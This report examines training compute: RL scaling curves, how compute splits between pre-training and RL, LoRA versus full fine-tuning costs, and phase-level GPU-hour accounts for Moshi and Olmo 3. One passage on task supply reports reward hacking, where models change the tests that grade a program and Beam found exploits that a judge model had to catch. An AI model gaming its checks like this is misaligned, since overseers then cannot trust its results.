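They began with runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, changing one part of the method at a time. They combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed the components one by one in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. In the last stage they trained with the full recipe for 100,000 GPU-hours. The study fits this curve to the results:

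R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the share of answers that are correct, R₀ is its starting value, and C is compute in GPU-hours. A is the ceiling that performance approaches in a very long run. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

With B equal to 2, close to the value for ScaleRL in one comparison, the model has 50% of the possible gain at C_mid. Doubling the compute raises this to 80%, a second doubling to 94%, and a third to about 98%. The third doubling takes four times as many additional GPU-hours as the first but adds about a seventh as much gain.

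A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest ScaleRL run closely predicted the rest. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted performance up to 45,000 GPU-hours. These forecasts are useful but need far more compute than the small-model ladders used in pre-training. The four-rung ladder in the earlier example used less than 1% of the target run's compute, while the forecast for the longest ScaleRL run used half.

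Some changes raise the ceiling, while others help the model reach it sooner. In the early tests, using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, well outside the error margin of 0.02. This change reduced small differences between the probabilities that the generators and trainers calculated. Keeping the generators running during updates mostly improved efficiency. Because the study measures compute in GPU-hours, faster software changes the curve even if the number of operations stays the same.

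A method that does well in a short run may fall behind later. Allowing longer answers or using larger batches slowed progress at first but led to a higher performance ceiling. Small tests can therefore lead a team to choose the wrong recipe for a large run, unless it fits a curve to each method's results to project later performance.

The ceiling is hard to measure. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the ScaleRL curve with a simpler one that has no ceiling, where each tenfold increase in compute improves performance by the same amount. Both fit the observed results almost perfectly, because most runs stop long before performance levels off. Predictions in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but those for coding and planning varied more. Reflection AI likewise saw no plateau in Beam's results, so that run had not reached a ceiling, but it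 is unknown how far the gains would continue.

### Whether reinforcement learning will overtake pre-training

Beam's reinforcement learning has probably already used more GPU-hours than its pre-training. Whether this will become normal is disputed. Kourabi and Patel see scaling reinforcement learning as the main route to new capabilities, though they also credit pre-training for much of the progress at Anthropic, Google and xAI.

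Epoch AI expects the rapid growth of reinforcement learning to slow. If post-training takes 1% of a budget, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. If it takes half, the same increase makes the total five and a half times as large. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning post-training could grow tenfold every four months, and wrote in September 2025 that growth at the current rate could not continue for much more than a year. After that, pre-training and post-training would both have to grow with the overall supply of compute, though reinforcement learning could still remain larger than pre-training.

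The best controlled evidence on how to divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning comes from small models that play chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. They fitted a formula to the results to find the best split for each compute budget. As the budget and model size grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% of total FLOP to 28%.

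That supports using a larger share of compute for reinforcement learning in larger projects, but 28% is well below half. Starting from a weak pre-trained model also gave limited gains, even though it left more compute for reinforcement learning. The researchers found a similar relationship between pre-training and later gains in a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. But their largest budget was 10²¹ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to pre-train Olmo 3's larger model. Chess puzzles are also much narrower than the work developers want agents to do.

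Results from larger models also suggest that the stages complement each other. In ScaleRL, the mixture-of-experts model outperformed the eight-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the loss in continued pre-training led to better results from reinforcement learning. A developer that neglects pre-training may therefore get less from each additional GPU-hour of reinforcement learning.

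A shortage of good tasks may limit reinforcement learning before compute does. Pre-training could use text that people had already written, but developers must build most reinforcement-learning tasks and a reliable way to score them. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies selling training environments, and report that a copy of one website often costs about $20,000. Reflection AI collected several million tasks for Beam but kept only about one million after checking their quality and difficulty.

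Tasks also become less useful as the model improves. Once it solves a problem every time, all the scores in the group are equal and the model learns nothing from them. ScaleRL permanently removes a problem when the model gets it right in at least 90% of attempts. Models can also earn a reward without doing the task, for example by changing the tests that grade a program. Reflection AI used a judge model to look for such cases and updated the judge's instructions during the run as Beam found new exploits.

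Adding GPUs lets the generators work on more answers at once, but it does not remove the wait for long rollouts, because each answer is still generated one token at a time and an agent may have to wait for other software. If the trainers continue without the slowest answers, those answers come from an increasingly outdated version of the model. For Beam, the tokens used in training were on average five updates old. Longer tasks also slow the experiments needed to improve the recipe, and Epoch AI notes that these experiments become more expensive as models grow.

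The question may become harder to answer if developers stop separating the stages. Song and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model in a system that can mix ordinary text and the model's own answers in the same training run. The model was more accurate on reasoning puzzles than one trained in separate stages with the same total compute. For a large model trained this way, anyone making the comparison would have to divide the compute by type of data and count generating answers separately from training on them.

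## Task-specific fine-tuning

A company can train a finished model further on examples of one job it needs done reliably, such as handling insurance claims in a set order. Some developers do this themselves, as Kyutai did to make Moshi a useful assistant, but often a customer does it, through a developer's paid service or on a downloaded open model. The method is usually supervised fine-tuning, as in post-training, but with far less data.

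### Data, passes and output

OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, requires at least 10 examples, each pairing a prompt with the desired answer, and recommends starting with 50. Research projects use more. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) taught models to follow fixed procedures using 1,912 conversations about travel bookings, 2,700 about insurance claims and 6,264 about support for Zoom's video software. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) used 15,000 to 104,000 examples per skill for broader skills such as mathematics and coding.

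With so little data, the model usually trains on each example several times. It improves during the first few passes, then starts to memorise the examples and may get worse on new ones. Dennis and colleagues allowed 10 or 20 passes for full fine-tuning, but the models performed best after two to four. OpenAI saves a checkpoint after each pass and keeps the last three, so a customer can go back to an earlier version.

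OpenAI's fine-tuning customers get the name of a private model that they can use through its service. Someone who fine-tunes an open model gets either a complete new set of parameters or a small file to use with the original ones.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

*Full fine-tuning* updates every parameter. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and trains two small matrices alongside each large one. If W is a matrix with N rows and N columns, LoRA replaces it with

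W′ = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

A has r rows and N columns, B has N rows and r columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The *rank*, r, limits how complex a change the small matrices can make. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when fine-tuning begins. If N is 4,096 and r is 16, A and B together have 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W.

After training, the user can add the product of the small matrices to W, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. Alternatively, a company can keep many customers' small matrices, called *adapters*, on one server with a single copy of the base model. Microsoft uses LoRA for the fine-tuning service it offers customers.

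LoRA saves only about a third of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows why by counting the matrix products. The table converts that count to FLOP per original parameter per token and, like the rule of six, leaves out attention.

| Calculation | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 2 | 2 |
| How the error depends on each matrix's inputs | 2 | 2 |
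| How the error depends on the original parameters | 2 | 0 |
| All work on the small matrices | 0 | 12r/N |
| Total | 6 | 4 + 12r/N |

In a model with a width of 4,096, LoRA takes about 4.05 floating-point operations per model parameter per token at rank 16 and 4.75 at rank 256. It skips only the calculation of how to change the frozen parameters. The GPU still has to run the whole model forward and pass the error back through the frozen layers to reach the small matrices that LoRA trains in earlier layers.

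LoRA saves much more memory than compute. A common setup for full fine-tuning needs 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages that the optimiser uses. A model with eight billion parameters therefore needs 128 gigabytes. With LoRA, the frozen parameters take up 16 gigabytes, and a rank-16 adapter with 44 million parameters adds 0.7 gigabytes. Both methods also need memory for intermediate results, and LoRA reduces this part much less.

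LoRA can fit on a single 80-gigabyte GPU when full fine-tuning does not. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) cites a figure of more than 100 gigabytes for fully fine-tuning a model with seven billion parameters. Dennis and colleagues used eight A100s to fully fine-tune a model of this size.

### The conditions for matching full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab tested whether LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, including a mixture-of-experts model. The lab varied LoRA's rank from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates for every setup, because a single rate could favour one method. In the supervised tests, it trained the models for one pass on the Tülu 3 instruction data or part of the OpenThoughts3 reasoning data and compared the losses. It also ran reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

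In the supervised tests, high-rank LoRA learned about as quickly as full fine-tuning. Low-rank LoRA kept up at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on its rank, apparently because the adapter had run out of capacity. LoRA also had to cover all the layers, especially the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters. Restricting it to the attention layers gave worse results, even with the same number of trainable parameters. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. In some tests, large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank didn't help.

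The study also gives a rough way to check whether an adapter is large enough. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a typical language-model dataset contains at most about 1 bit of information per token. A dataset of 10 million tokens therefore contains up to about 10 million bits, while the rank-16 adapter above could store about 87 million. A dataset of 10 billion tokens contains up to about 10 billion bits, roughly seven times the capacity of even a rank-256 adapter. This method overstates the capacity an adapter needs, because a model can learn a task without memorising the data.

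Reinforcement learning needs much less adapter capacity than supervised fine-tuning, because each answer receives only one score. In one experiment, a model trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which gives 320,000 bits of information if each score provides one bit. A rank-1 LoRA adapter for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model has about three million parameters, and LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at that rank.

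### Later evidence

Studies from 2026 support the emphasis on learning rates. Lee and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA with nine proposed improvements and found that, with tuned learning rates, all ten methods reached peak scores within 1 to 2% of each other. Of 64 earlier papers on LoRA variants, 46 had reported results at a fixed learning rate. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) found that differences in batch size had also distorted such comparisons. It suggests searching for a good batch size with a smaller model and a low rank, which uses less compute.

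The learning rate can also determine whether LoRA appears to match full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a model to detect unsafe prompts. At the learning rates chosen in advance, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. Both methods did best in validation at a quarter of those rates, where LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%. The LoRA rate was ten times the full fine-tuning rate in both cases, so someone checking only the tenfold rule would have missed the problem.

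Dennis and colleagues present the strongest evidence against LoRA. Another language model scored their models from 1 to 5 on how well they carried out the procedures:

| Task | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom support | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

On travel bookings, the LoRA models finished nearly every conversation but often skipped steps or ended too soon. Full fine-tuning also did better on all three tasks under a second judge model, though by smaller margins. LoRA did worse even though it reached a lower loss on held-out conversations, 0.81 compared with 0.89 for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's supervised tests measured only loss, so they could have missed such a failure.

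However, Dennis and colleagues tried only one learning rate for LoRA, the one that proved four times too high for detecting unsafe prompts. They argue that a different rate would not have helped because the LoRA loss had already reached its minimum and begun to rise, but a sweep over learning rates would be a fairer test. They also increased α in proportion to the rank, which makes the updates larger at higher ranks and may explain why the travel scores fell. They found that a rank-128 adapter could reproduce at most 43 to 51% of the change that full fine-tuning made to the parameters, though a simpler change to the parameters might have taught the model the same procedure.

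Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters of an eight-billion-parameter model, which reached 91% on a test of school mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to do as well. But training so few parameters saves little more arithmetic than ordinary LoRA, because training still has to propagate the error back through the model.

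A larger adapter can reduce accuracy. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) found that accuracy on hard mathematics problems was 79% with a rank-1 adapter, 73% at rank 64 and 5% at rank 128. Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse, a difference Kazakov and Javat attribute to the batch size, the number of updates and the learning-rate schedule. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), where language models graded the answers, full fine-tuning scored 0.330 and LoRA 0.295 with the best grading setup and the same compute budget. With one simpler grading setup, the two methods scored almost the same.

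LoRA is a reasonable first choice for a small dataset, but finding good settings can use up the compute it saves. Four LoRA runs at different learning rates take about 2.7 times as much arithmetic as one full fine-tuning run.

### An eight-billion-parameter example

Suppose a customer fully fine-tunes a model with eight billion parameters for three passes over 10 million tokens. The model processes 30 million tokens in total:

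6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

At 30% utilisation, an H100 does about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the run takes about 1.3 GPU-hours. With LoRA it would take about 0.9.

Meta pre-trained the same model, Llama 3 8B, on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. This is 500,000 times as much compute as the fine-tuning run, or about 670,000 H100-hours at the same utilisation. The ratio depends only on the number of tokens in each run, because the model's size cancels out.

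Small jobs often use GPUs less efficiently. If the software processed one short example at a time and utilisation fell to 1%, as in Enskat and Wiesner's tests, the same run would take about 40 GPU-hours. In very small jobs, computation accounts for little of the total time. The sample job in OpenAI's guide trained on 1,700 tokens and finished about 15 minutes after the customer created it. An H100 could do that much training on the eight-billion-parameter model in under a second, so most of the 15 minutes probably went to waiting and set-up.

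### Domain corpora and reinforcement fine-tuning

Adapting a model can take much more compute if it has to learn a whole field, such as law or medicine. In *continued pre-training*, a company trains an existing model on a large body of text from that field. LoRA is less suitable for this because the text may contain more information than the adapter can store.

*Reinforcement fine-tuning* applies reinforcement learning to a particular task. It can start with a few thousand problems, but the model generates many answers to each. LoRA reduces the arithmetic for training on those answers but not for generating them, so the total for both steps falls from about 8 to 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

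The table compares these jobs for the eight-billion-parameter model. It assumes a domain corpus of 10 billion tokens and, for reinforcement fine-tuning, 10,000 problems, each with 32 answers of 1,000 tokens.

| Job | Tokens processed | FLOP | Relative to the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 30 million | 9.7 × 10¹⁷ | 0.7 |
| Full fine-tuning (the example) | 30 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning, all parameters | 320 million | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 14 |
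| Continued pre-training | 10 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 330 |
| Pre-training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 500,000 |

Cursor used both methods to build its programming model Composer 2, at a far larger scale. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 32 billion active parameters, and continued its pre-training on data that was mostly code. It then ran reinforcement learning on programming tasks, updating all the parameters.

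About a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to a Cursor executive quoted in eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's own training therefore took about three times as much compute as the base model. Composer 2.5 used the same base model and 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor's reported share of that model's compute was 85%. If that figure uses the same accounting, Cursor's own training compute nearly doubled from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5. Projects of this size also matter for the European Union's rules on companies that modify models.

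### The total across users

Small runs could add up, because many people can fine-tune the same model. If 500,000 users each ran the example once, together they would use as much compute as pre-training the model. If each user ran it at five learning rates, 100,000 users would use the same amount.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable total, but there is some evidence from Hugging Face's Hub, a public site for sharing models. Zhao and colleagues listed 47,929 models there and found training logs in 14,370 of the open repositories they considered. If each repository with logs held one run the size of the example, the runs would take about 19,000 H100-hours in total, or 3% of the pre-training run.

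The real figure could be very different. Zhao and colleagues examined 232 of the Hub's community runs in detail, and the models whose size they could identify ranged from 0.1 billion to 70 billion parameters. At least 82 of the runs used LoRA. Only 141 had a recorded training time, which isn't enough to determine how many GPUs a run used. The Hub also leaves out models that companies keep private, and probably most failed or discarded trials.

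A few large projects may use more compute than all the small ones combined. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on one trillion tokens takes 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as 133,000 runs of the example. Counting fine-tuned models would therefore be a poor way to estimate the total compute used for fine-tuning.

The amount of fine-tuning on commercial platforms is also unclear, and one of them is closing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access to its self-service platform in May 2026, and remaining customers won't be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will stay available until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. Some customers may move their training to open models, where runs would be even harder to count.

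## Two projects counted phase by phase: Moshi and Olmo 3

Public repositories leave out most private and failed runs, so a full count of a project's compute requires the developer's own records. The studies of Moshi and Olmo 3 are probably the fullest public accounts based on such records. Both measure compute in H100 GPU-hours and separate final runs from development. The Moshi study includes data on individual runs, while the Olmo 3 study covers more training stages, including reinforcement learning.

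### How the Moshi study counted compute

Kyutai developed Moshi over nine months and kept detailed training logs, which it shared with López-Rauhut and colleagues, a group of outside researchers at French public laboratories. Moshi has four modules:

- The *language backbone*, Helium, is a text model that Kyutai trained from scratch. Its parameters are the starting point for the main model.
- The *tokenizer*, Mimi, turns sound into tokens and tokens back into sound.
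- The *main model* has seven billion parameters. It takes in speech tokens and produces new ones.
- The *data generator* turns written conversations into synthetic speech for fine-tuning.

The logs cover 3,534 runs on the last three modules. For the language backbone, Kyutai supplied only the total compute and the compute of the final run.

The whole project took 372 GPU-years, or about 3.26 million GPU-hours, which equals about 500 GPUs running continuously for nine months. Kyutai used a cluster in Paris with 1,016 GPUs, and for three months it also rented machines at an undisclosed location. In the early months it ran many short jobs on a few GPUs. Most of the compute went into a few large runs, long pre-training runs in particular.

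López-Rauhut and colleagues divided the same compute in two ways, by purpose and by phase. A pre-training run that tested a learning rate, for example, counts as tuning by purpose and as pre-training by phase, so percentages from the two breakdowns can't be added together.

### What the compute was for

The GPU-years in this table follow from the published percentages.

| Purpose | Share of compute | GPU-years |
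|---|---|---|
| Architecture design and hyperparameter tuning | 71% | 264 |
| Debugging and failed runs | almost 14% | 51 |
| Ablations and safety analyses | 11% | 41 |
| Final training runs | under 4% | 14 |

The development multiplier for the whole project is about 26. Design and tuning alone took almost 19 times as much compute as the final runs. This category includes runs for ideas that Kyutai later dropped, because those runs still helped the team choose a direction.

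In this study, a *failed run* is one that performed so badly that the team couldn't use it even to choose hyperparameters. Runs failed because of bugs, badly set hyperparameters or unsuitable architectures. The term is narrower than in everyday use, since a run with a poor learning rate could count as tuning if it helped the team rule that rate out.

López-Rauhut and colleagues recommend better debugging and earlier diagnosis of failing runs. That could save a good deal of compute, but even if Kyutai had avoided every failed run and all debugging, the project would still have taken about 320 GPU-years, more than 22 times as much as the final runs.

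The ablations and safety analyses took nearly three times as much compute as the final runs. Kyutai used them to check its design choices, write the scientific paper and prepare the model for release. A developer that published no paper could skip some of this work but would know less about why its model performed well.

The percentages come from the revised version of the study. A preliminary version put design and tuning at 75% and ablations and safety analyses at 8%, with the same total. The division between these categories is partly a matter of judgement, since the same training job can help a team choose a design or justify it afterwards.

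López-Rauhut and colleagues also looked at what the GPUs did within each run, excluding the language backbone. Updating the parameters took 90% of the compute. Another 2.8% went to *validation*, which regularly measures the model's error on data held back from training. The remaining 7.2% went to more detailed evaluations, which saved the model's outputs and sometimes scored them with other models. About a quarter of the evaluation compute produced speech samples for people to judge.

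Validation and evaluation together took more than twice as much compute as all the final runs. Kyutai ran the evaluations periodically in case someone later needed the results. López-Rauhut and colleagues suggest checks that use less compute and run less often. Halving the evaluations would have saved about 11 or 12 GPU-years, roughly four fifths of what the final runs used. But fewer checks could let a failing run continue for longer, which would offset some of the saving.

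### Compute by module and phase

Pre-training the main model took 35% of the project's compute, or about 130 GPU-years. Experimentation took 25%, the language backbone 14%, and fine-tuning the main model less than 1%. The remaining quarter went to post-training of the main model, the other two modules and failed runs. All the work on the main model came to about 60%, which overlaps with the 25% for experimentation.

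Counting only the final runs gives a very different breakdown. The language backbone accounts for 57% of their compute, pre-training of the main model for 37%, and everything else for 6%. Experimentation is left out because it produced no released parameters. The backbone used about a seventh of the project's total compute, but someone who saw only the final-run figures might think it used most of it.

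López-Rauhut and colleagues calculated, for each module and phase, what percentage of the compute went into the final run. The multipliers in the last column are the inverse of those percentages.

| Module | Phase | Final run's share of the phase's compute | Development multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language backbone | all training | 15.5% | 6.5 |
| Data generator | post-training | 10.6% | 9 |
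| Data generator | fine-tuning | 8.2% | 12 |
| Main model | pre-training | 4.0% | 25 |
| Main model | fine-tuning | 2.0% | 50 |
| Main model | post-training | 0.9% | 111 |
| Tokenizer | all training | 1.0% | 100 |

A phase can have a high multiplier and still use little compute. Fine-tuning the main model has a multiplier of 50, but the whole phase took less than four GPU-years. Its final run took at most about 650 GPU-hours, so even modest testing would produce a large multiplier. The multiplier for the main model as a whole is around 40, higher than the 25 for pre-training, probably because the total also includes experimentation, which has no final run.

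López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the gap between the text model and the speech model to novelty. The data generator also fits this explanation. It is a variant of the main model with slightly different post-training and fine-tuning, so Kyutai could build it with much less exploration.

The speech model has a higher multiplier than its text backbone mainly because its development took about five times as much compute, about 217 GPU-years compared with 44. Its final runs were also smaller, which raises the multiplier, but the difference (about 5.6 GPU-years compared with 8) is too small to explain the gap.

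The tokenizer's multiplier of 100 is harder to explain, because López-Rauhut and colleagues group the tokenizer with the language backbone as a more standard module that needed no separate exploratory phase. Its final run may have been small, or the tokenizer may have been less standard than they describe. The study doesn't measure novelty independently, so the explanation rests on a comparison of four modules from one project.

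### A few runs used most of the compute

The number of runs indicates little about how much compute they used. The next table groups the 3,534 logged runs by *compute intensity*, the GPU-time a single run takes. It combines some of the study's eight categories and excludes the language backbone, which has no individual records.

| GPU-time of the run | Share of runs | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|
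| Under one GPU-day | 42% | at most 1.3% |
| One GPU-day to about one GPU-month | 45% | 10 to 11% |
| About one GPU-month to three GPU-years | 12.5% | 59% |
| Over three GPU-years | 0.5% | 30% |

The last two rows together contain the 13% of runs that used 89% of the compute. These roughly 460 runs averaged about 5,400 GPU-hours each, while the other 3,070 or so averaged about 100. The average across all logged runs was about 790 GPU-hours, slightly more than a GPU-month, and only about one run in eight was larger than that.

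Only 19 runs took more than three GPU-years each, averaging about five GPU-years, or 44,000 GPU-hours. Cancelling one of them halfway through would have saved as much compute as skipping more than 200 of the smaller runs. Jobs under a GPU-day were mostly debugging, fine-tuning and tokenizer training.

The preliminary version of the study counted 1,479 failed runs, or 42% of the logged runs, which used around a tenth of the project's compute. The average failed run used roughly 200 GPU-hours and only five used more than a GPU-year, so most of the compute lost to failures went to the smaller ones.

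Ablations were fewer but larger than failed runs. The same version lists 139, of which 12 took more than a GPU-year, and by its figures an average ablation used about eight times as much compute as an average failed run. Kyutai may have had to train a model for a long time to tell whether removing an element had done harm, while many failures may have been obvious much sooner.

Run sizes also differed between the phases of the main model. Only pre-training had runs above five GPU-years, and they used 43% of that phase's compute. In post-training, runs under a GPU-year used 60% of the compute. In fine-tuning, no run exceeded a GPU-month, and runs under a GPU-week used 66% of the compute.

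The text of the study does not give the number of runs in each phase. The largest pre-training runs used about 56 GPU-years in total, so there can't have been more than 11 runs above five GPU-years.

The final pre-training run took about 5.2 GPU-years, or about 46,000 GPU-hours. Kyutai therefore probably trained the main model several times at close to full scale or beyond it. It could do this because a full run was fairly small. Pre-training the larger Olmo 3 model took more than 20 times as many GPU-hours.

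### Limits of the Moshi data

Kyutai's logs record the size of each run precisely, but sorting the runs into phases required interpretation. The researchers relied on a Kyutai employee to extract the data and answer questions about it. The phase totals exclude failed runs. If failed runs used the same share of compute in every part of the project, assigning them to phases would raise main-model pre-training from 35% to about 39%.

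The total also excludes data collection, processing and storage, because López-Rauhut and colleagues lacked detailed information about them. It includes training the data generator, but probably not running it to produce the 20,000 hours of synthetic speech used for fine-tuning. The study has no reinforcement-learning phase, so we can't tell from it how much compute that phase would add to a similar project.

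The final run's share of a project's compute depends on how much of the project's other work is counted. López-Rauhut and colleagues compare Moshi with BLOOM, a large multilingual language model whose final run took 31% of the counted compute, about eight times Moshi's percentage. But the BLOOM count covers only work on the cluster used for the final run. Counting any experiments run elsewhere would lower BLOOM's percentage, so the real difference between the projects could be smaller.

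The electricity estimate is less certain than the GPU-hours. López-Rauhut and colleagues estimate that the project used about 5.2 gigawatt-hours in total, assuming that GPU power averaged 95% of its rated maximum. If the average were 70%, the total would be 15% lower.

López-Rauhut and colleagues caution against applying their percentages directly to other projects. Moshi combined a new kind of model with a fairly small final run, and both would tend to raise its multiplier. The study is stronger evidence that multipliers can differ widely within one project, because the modules shared a developer and a type of hardware.

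### How the Olmo 3 study counted compute

Two of the Olmo 3 study's three authors work at the Allen Institute for AI, which built the models. Morrison and colleagues counted GPU-hours on the institute's training cluster in Texas and measured each GPU's power several times a second. Their total covers models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each in a Think and an Instruct version.

Developing and training the models took 8.34 million GPU-hours, or about 950 GPU-years. The final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours and development took 6.85 million, or 82.2% of the total. The development multiplier is therefore 5.6. The study doesn't give separate figures for tuning, ablations and failed runs.

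The 8.34 million GPU-hours exclude synthetic data generation, which the team ran on AMD processors. The published carbon figures imply that the whole project used about 12.3 gigawatt-hours, with 1.9 for final runs, 8.3 for development and 2.0 for data generation. With data generation included, the final runs account for about 16% of the energy.

### Development shares by stage

The multipliers in the last column follow from the study's GPU-hours.

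| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Development | Development share | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 2,418,870 | 97.5% | 40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 299,635 | 21,293 | 278,342 | 92.9% | 14 |
| DPO | 67,269 | 1,947 | 65,322 | 97.1% | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning: trainers | 503,049 | 35,605 | 467,444 | 92.9% | 14 |
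| Reinforcement learning: generators | 909,581 | 79,537 | 830,044 | 91.3% | 11 |
| Total | 8,335,040 | 1,485,329 | 6,849,711 | 82.2% | 5.6 |

Pre-training has the lowest development share but the most development hours, at 2.79 million, or 41% of all development on Olmo 3. DPO has the highest development share, at 97.1%, but only 1% of the development hours. A small improvement in pre-training experiments would therefore save the project more compute than a large one in DPO.

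Mid-training and data mixing used almost as much development compute as pre-training. For the smaller model, a final mid-training run took fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours, so the 2.42 million GPU-hours of development would cover about 500 such runs. The team may have run many more tests if most were shorter.

This row is broader than its name suggests, because its 62,183 final-run hours combine the final runs for mid-training and long-context extension. Some of the development hours probably went to long-context tests too. The row may also include experiments on the pre-training mixture, since the study does not show where these are counted. Combining the row with pre-training avoids this ambiguity. For the base models as a whole, development took 79.5% of the GPU-hours, and the multiplier was 4.9.

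Reinforcement learning took about 1.3 million GPU-hours of development across its two rows, more than the final pre-training run of the larger model. Development made up a slightly smaller share of generator hours than of trainer hours, perhaps because the final runs for the larger Think model used 2.5 times as many generator hours as trainer hours.

### Post-training's share of final and total hours

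The final runs understate post-training's part in the project. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning account for 138,382 of the final-run hours and 1,779,534 of all hours:

138,382 ÷ 1,485,329 ≈ 9%

1,779,534 ÷ 8,335,040 ≈ 21%

The share more than doubles because post-training has a higher multiplier than the project as a whole:

share of all hours = share of final-run hours × (multiplier of the stage ÷ multiplier of the project)

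Post-training has a multiplier of 12.9, compared with 5.6 for the project, so its share becomes 9.3% × (12.9 ÷ 5.6), or about 21%.

| Part of the project | Share of final-run hours | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 86% | 49% |
| Mid-training, long-context extension and data mixing | 4% | 30% |
| Post-training | 9% | 21% |

The share for mid-training and the work grouped with it changes even more, rising from 4% to 30%. Pre-training accounts for most of the GPU-hours in the final runs but just under half of the total.

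The 9% figure includes supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples as post-training. Counting that step as part of the shared base instead would lower post-training's share of final-run hours to 8%. The same adjustment can't be made for all hours, because the study doesn't split the hours spent developing supervised fine-tuning between reasoning and instruction data.

Including the energy used to generate synthetic data for post-training would have a larger effect in the opposite direction. If energy was split between phases in about the same way as GPU-hours, adding data generation would raise post-training's share of the energy from about a fifth to about a third.

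The 21% for post-training measures GPU time, and the figure would be much smaller in FLOP. Including development, reinforcement learning took 35% as many GPU-hours as pre-training. If all the runs had the same utilisation as the larger model's final runs, about 1.4% for reinforcement learning and 31% for pre-training, reinforcement learning would have used less than 2% as many FLOP as pre-training.

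### Why development took so much of the compute

Morrison and colleagues attribute pre-training's low development share to the size of its final runs. The experiments were smaller because the team developed its recipe on models of seven billion parameters or fewer. If the institute had trained only the smaller model and still used 2.79 million hours for development, the development share of pre-training would have been 92%, about the same as in post-training. Much of the difference between the two phases therefore comes from the final run of the 32-billion-parameter model.

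Final post-training runs are short, and there are many choices to test. The team had to choose data, reward functions, ways of generating answers and hyperparameters, and often had to train a model to compare the options. For mid-training, it had to run similar tests of data recipes and the order in which the model saw the data.

Morrison and colleagues also think longer pipelines increase the development share of a whole project. A developer that only pre-trains a model has one main cycle of experiments, while Olmo 3 had at least six. They expect the share to rise further as developers add stages, and suggest that AI systems that test training recipes automatically could also increase it.

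However, extra stages explain only part of the increase in development's share since the previous generation. In the 2025 study of the earlier OLMo models, development took about a third of the energy. That project focused on base models and included tests of mid-training recipes. The closest equivalent in Olmo 3 is base-model training, where development took 79.5% of the GPU-hours. Adding post-training raises this only to 82.2%, so most of the increase must come from more experimentation on the base models, unless the earlier records missed a large amount of work.

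The development share could also fall in a larger project. If the final pre-training runs had been ten times as large and everything else had stayed the same, development would have made up about 34% of the GPU-hours. In practice, a team planning such a run would probably do more and larger experiments first, so the share would depend on whether the experiments or the final runs grew faster.

### Limits of the Olmo 3 data

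Morrison and colleagues report the GPU-hours for each stage but not the number of runs, so the same total could come from a few long experiments or thousands of short ones. Their figures also don't show how much compute went into failures, so there is no Olmo 3 figure to compare with Moshi's 14% for debugging and failed runs.

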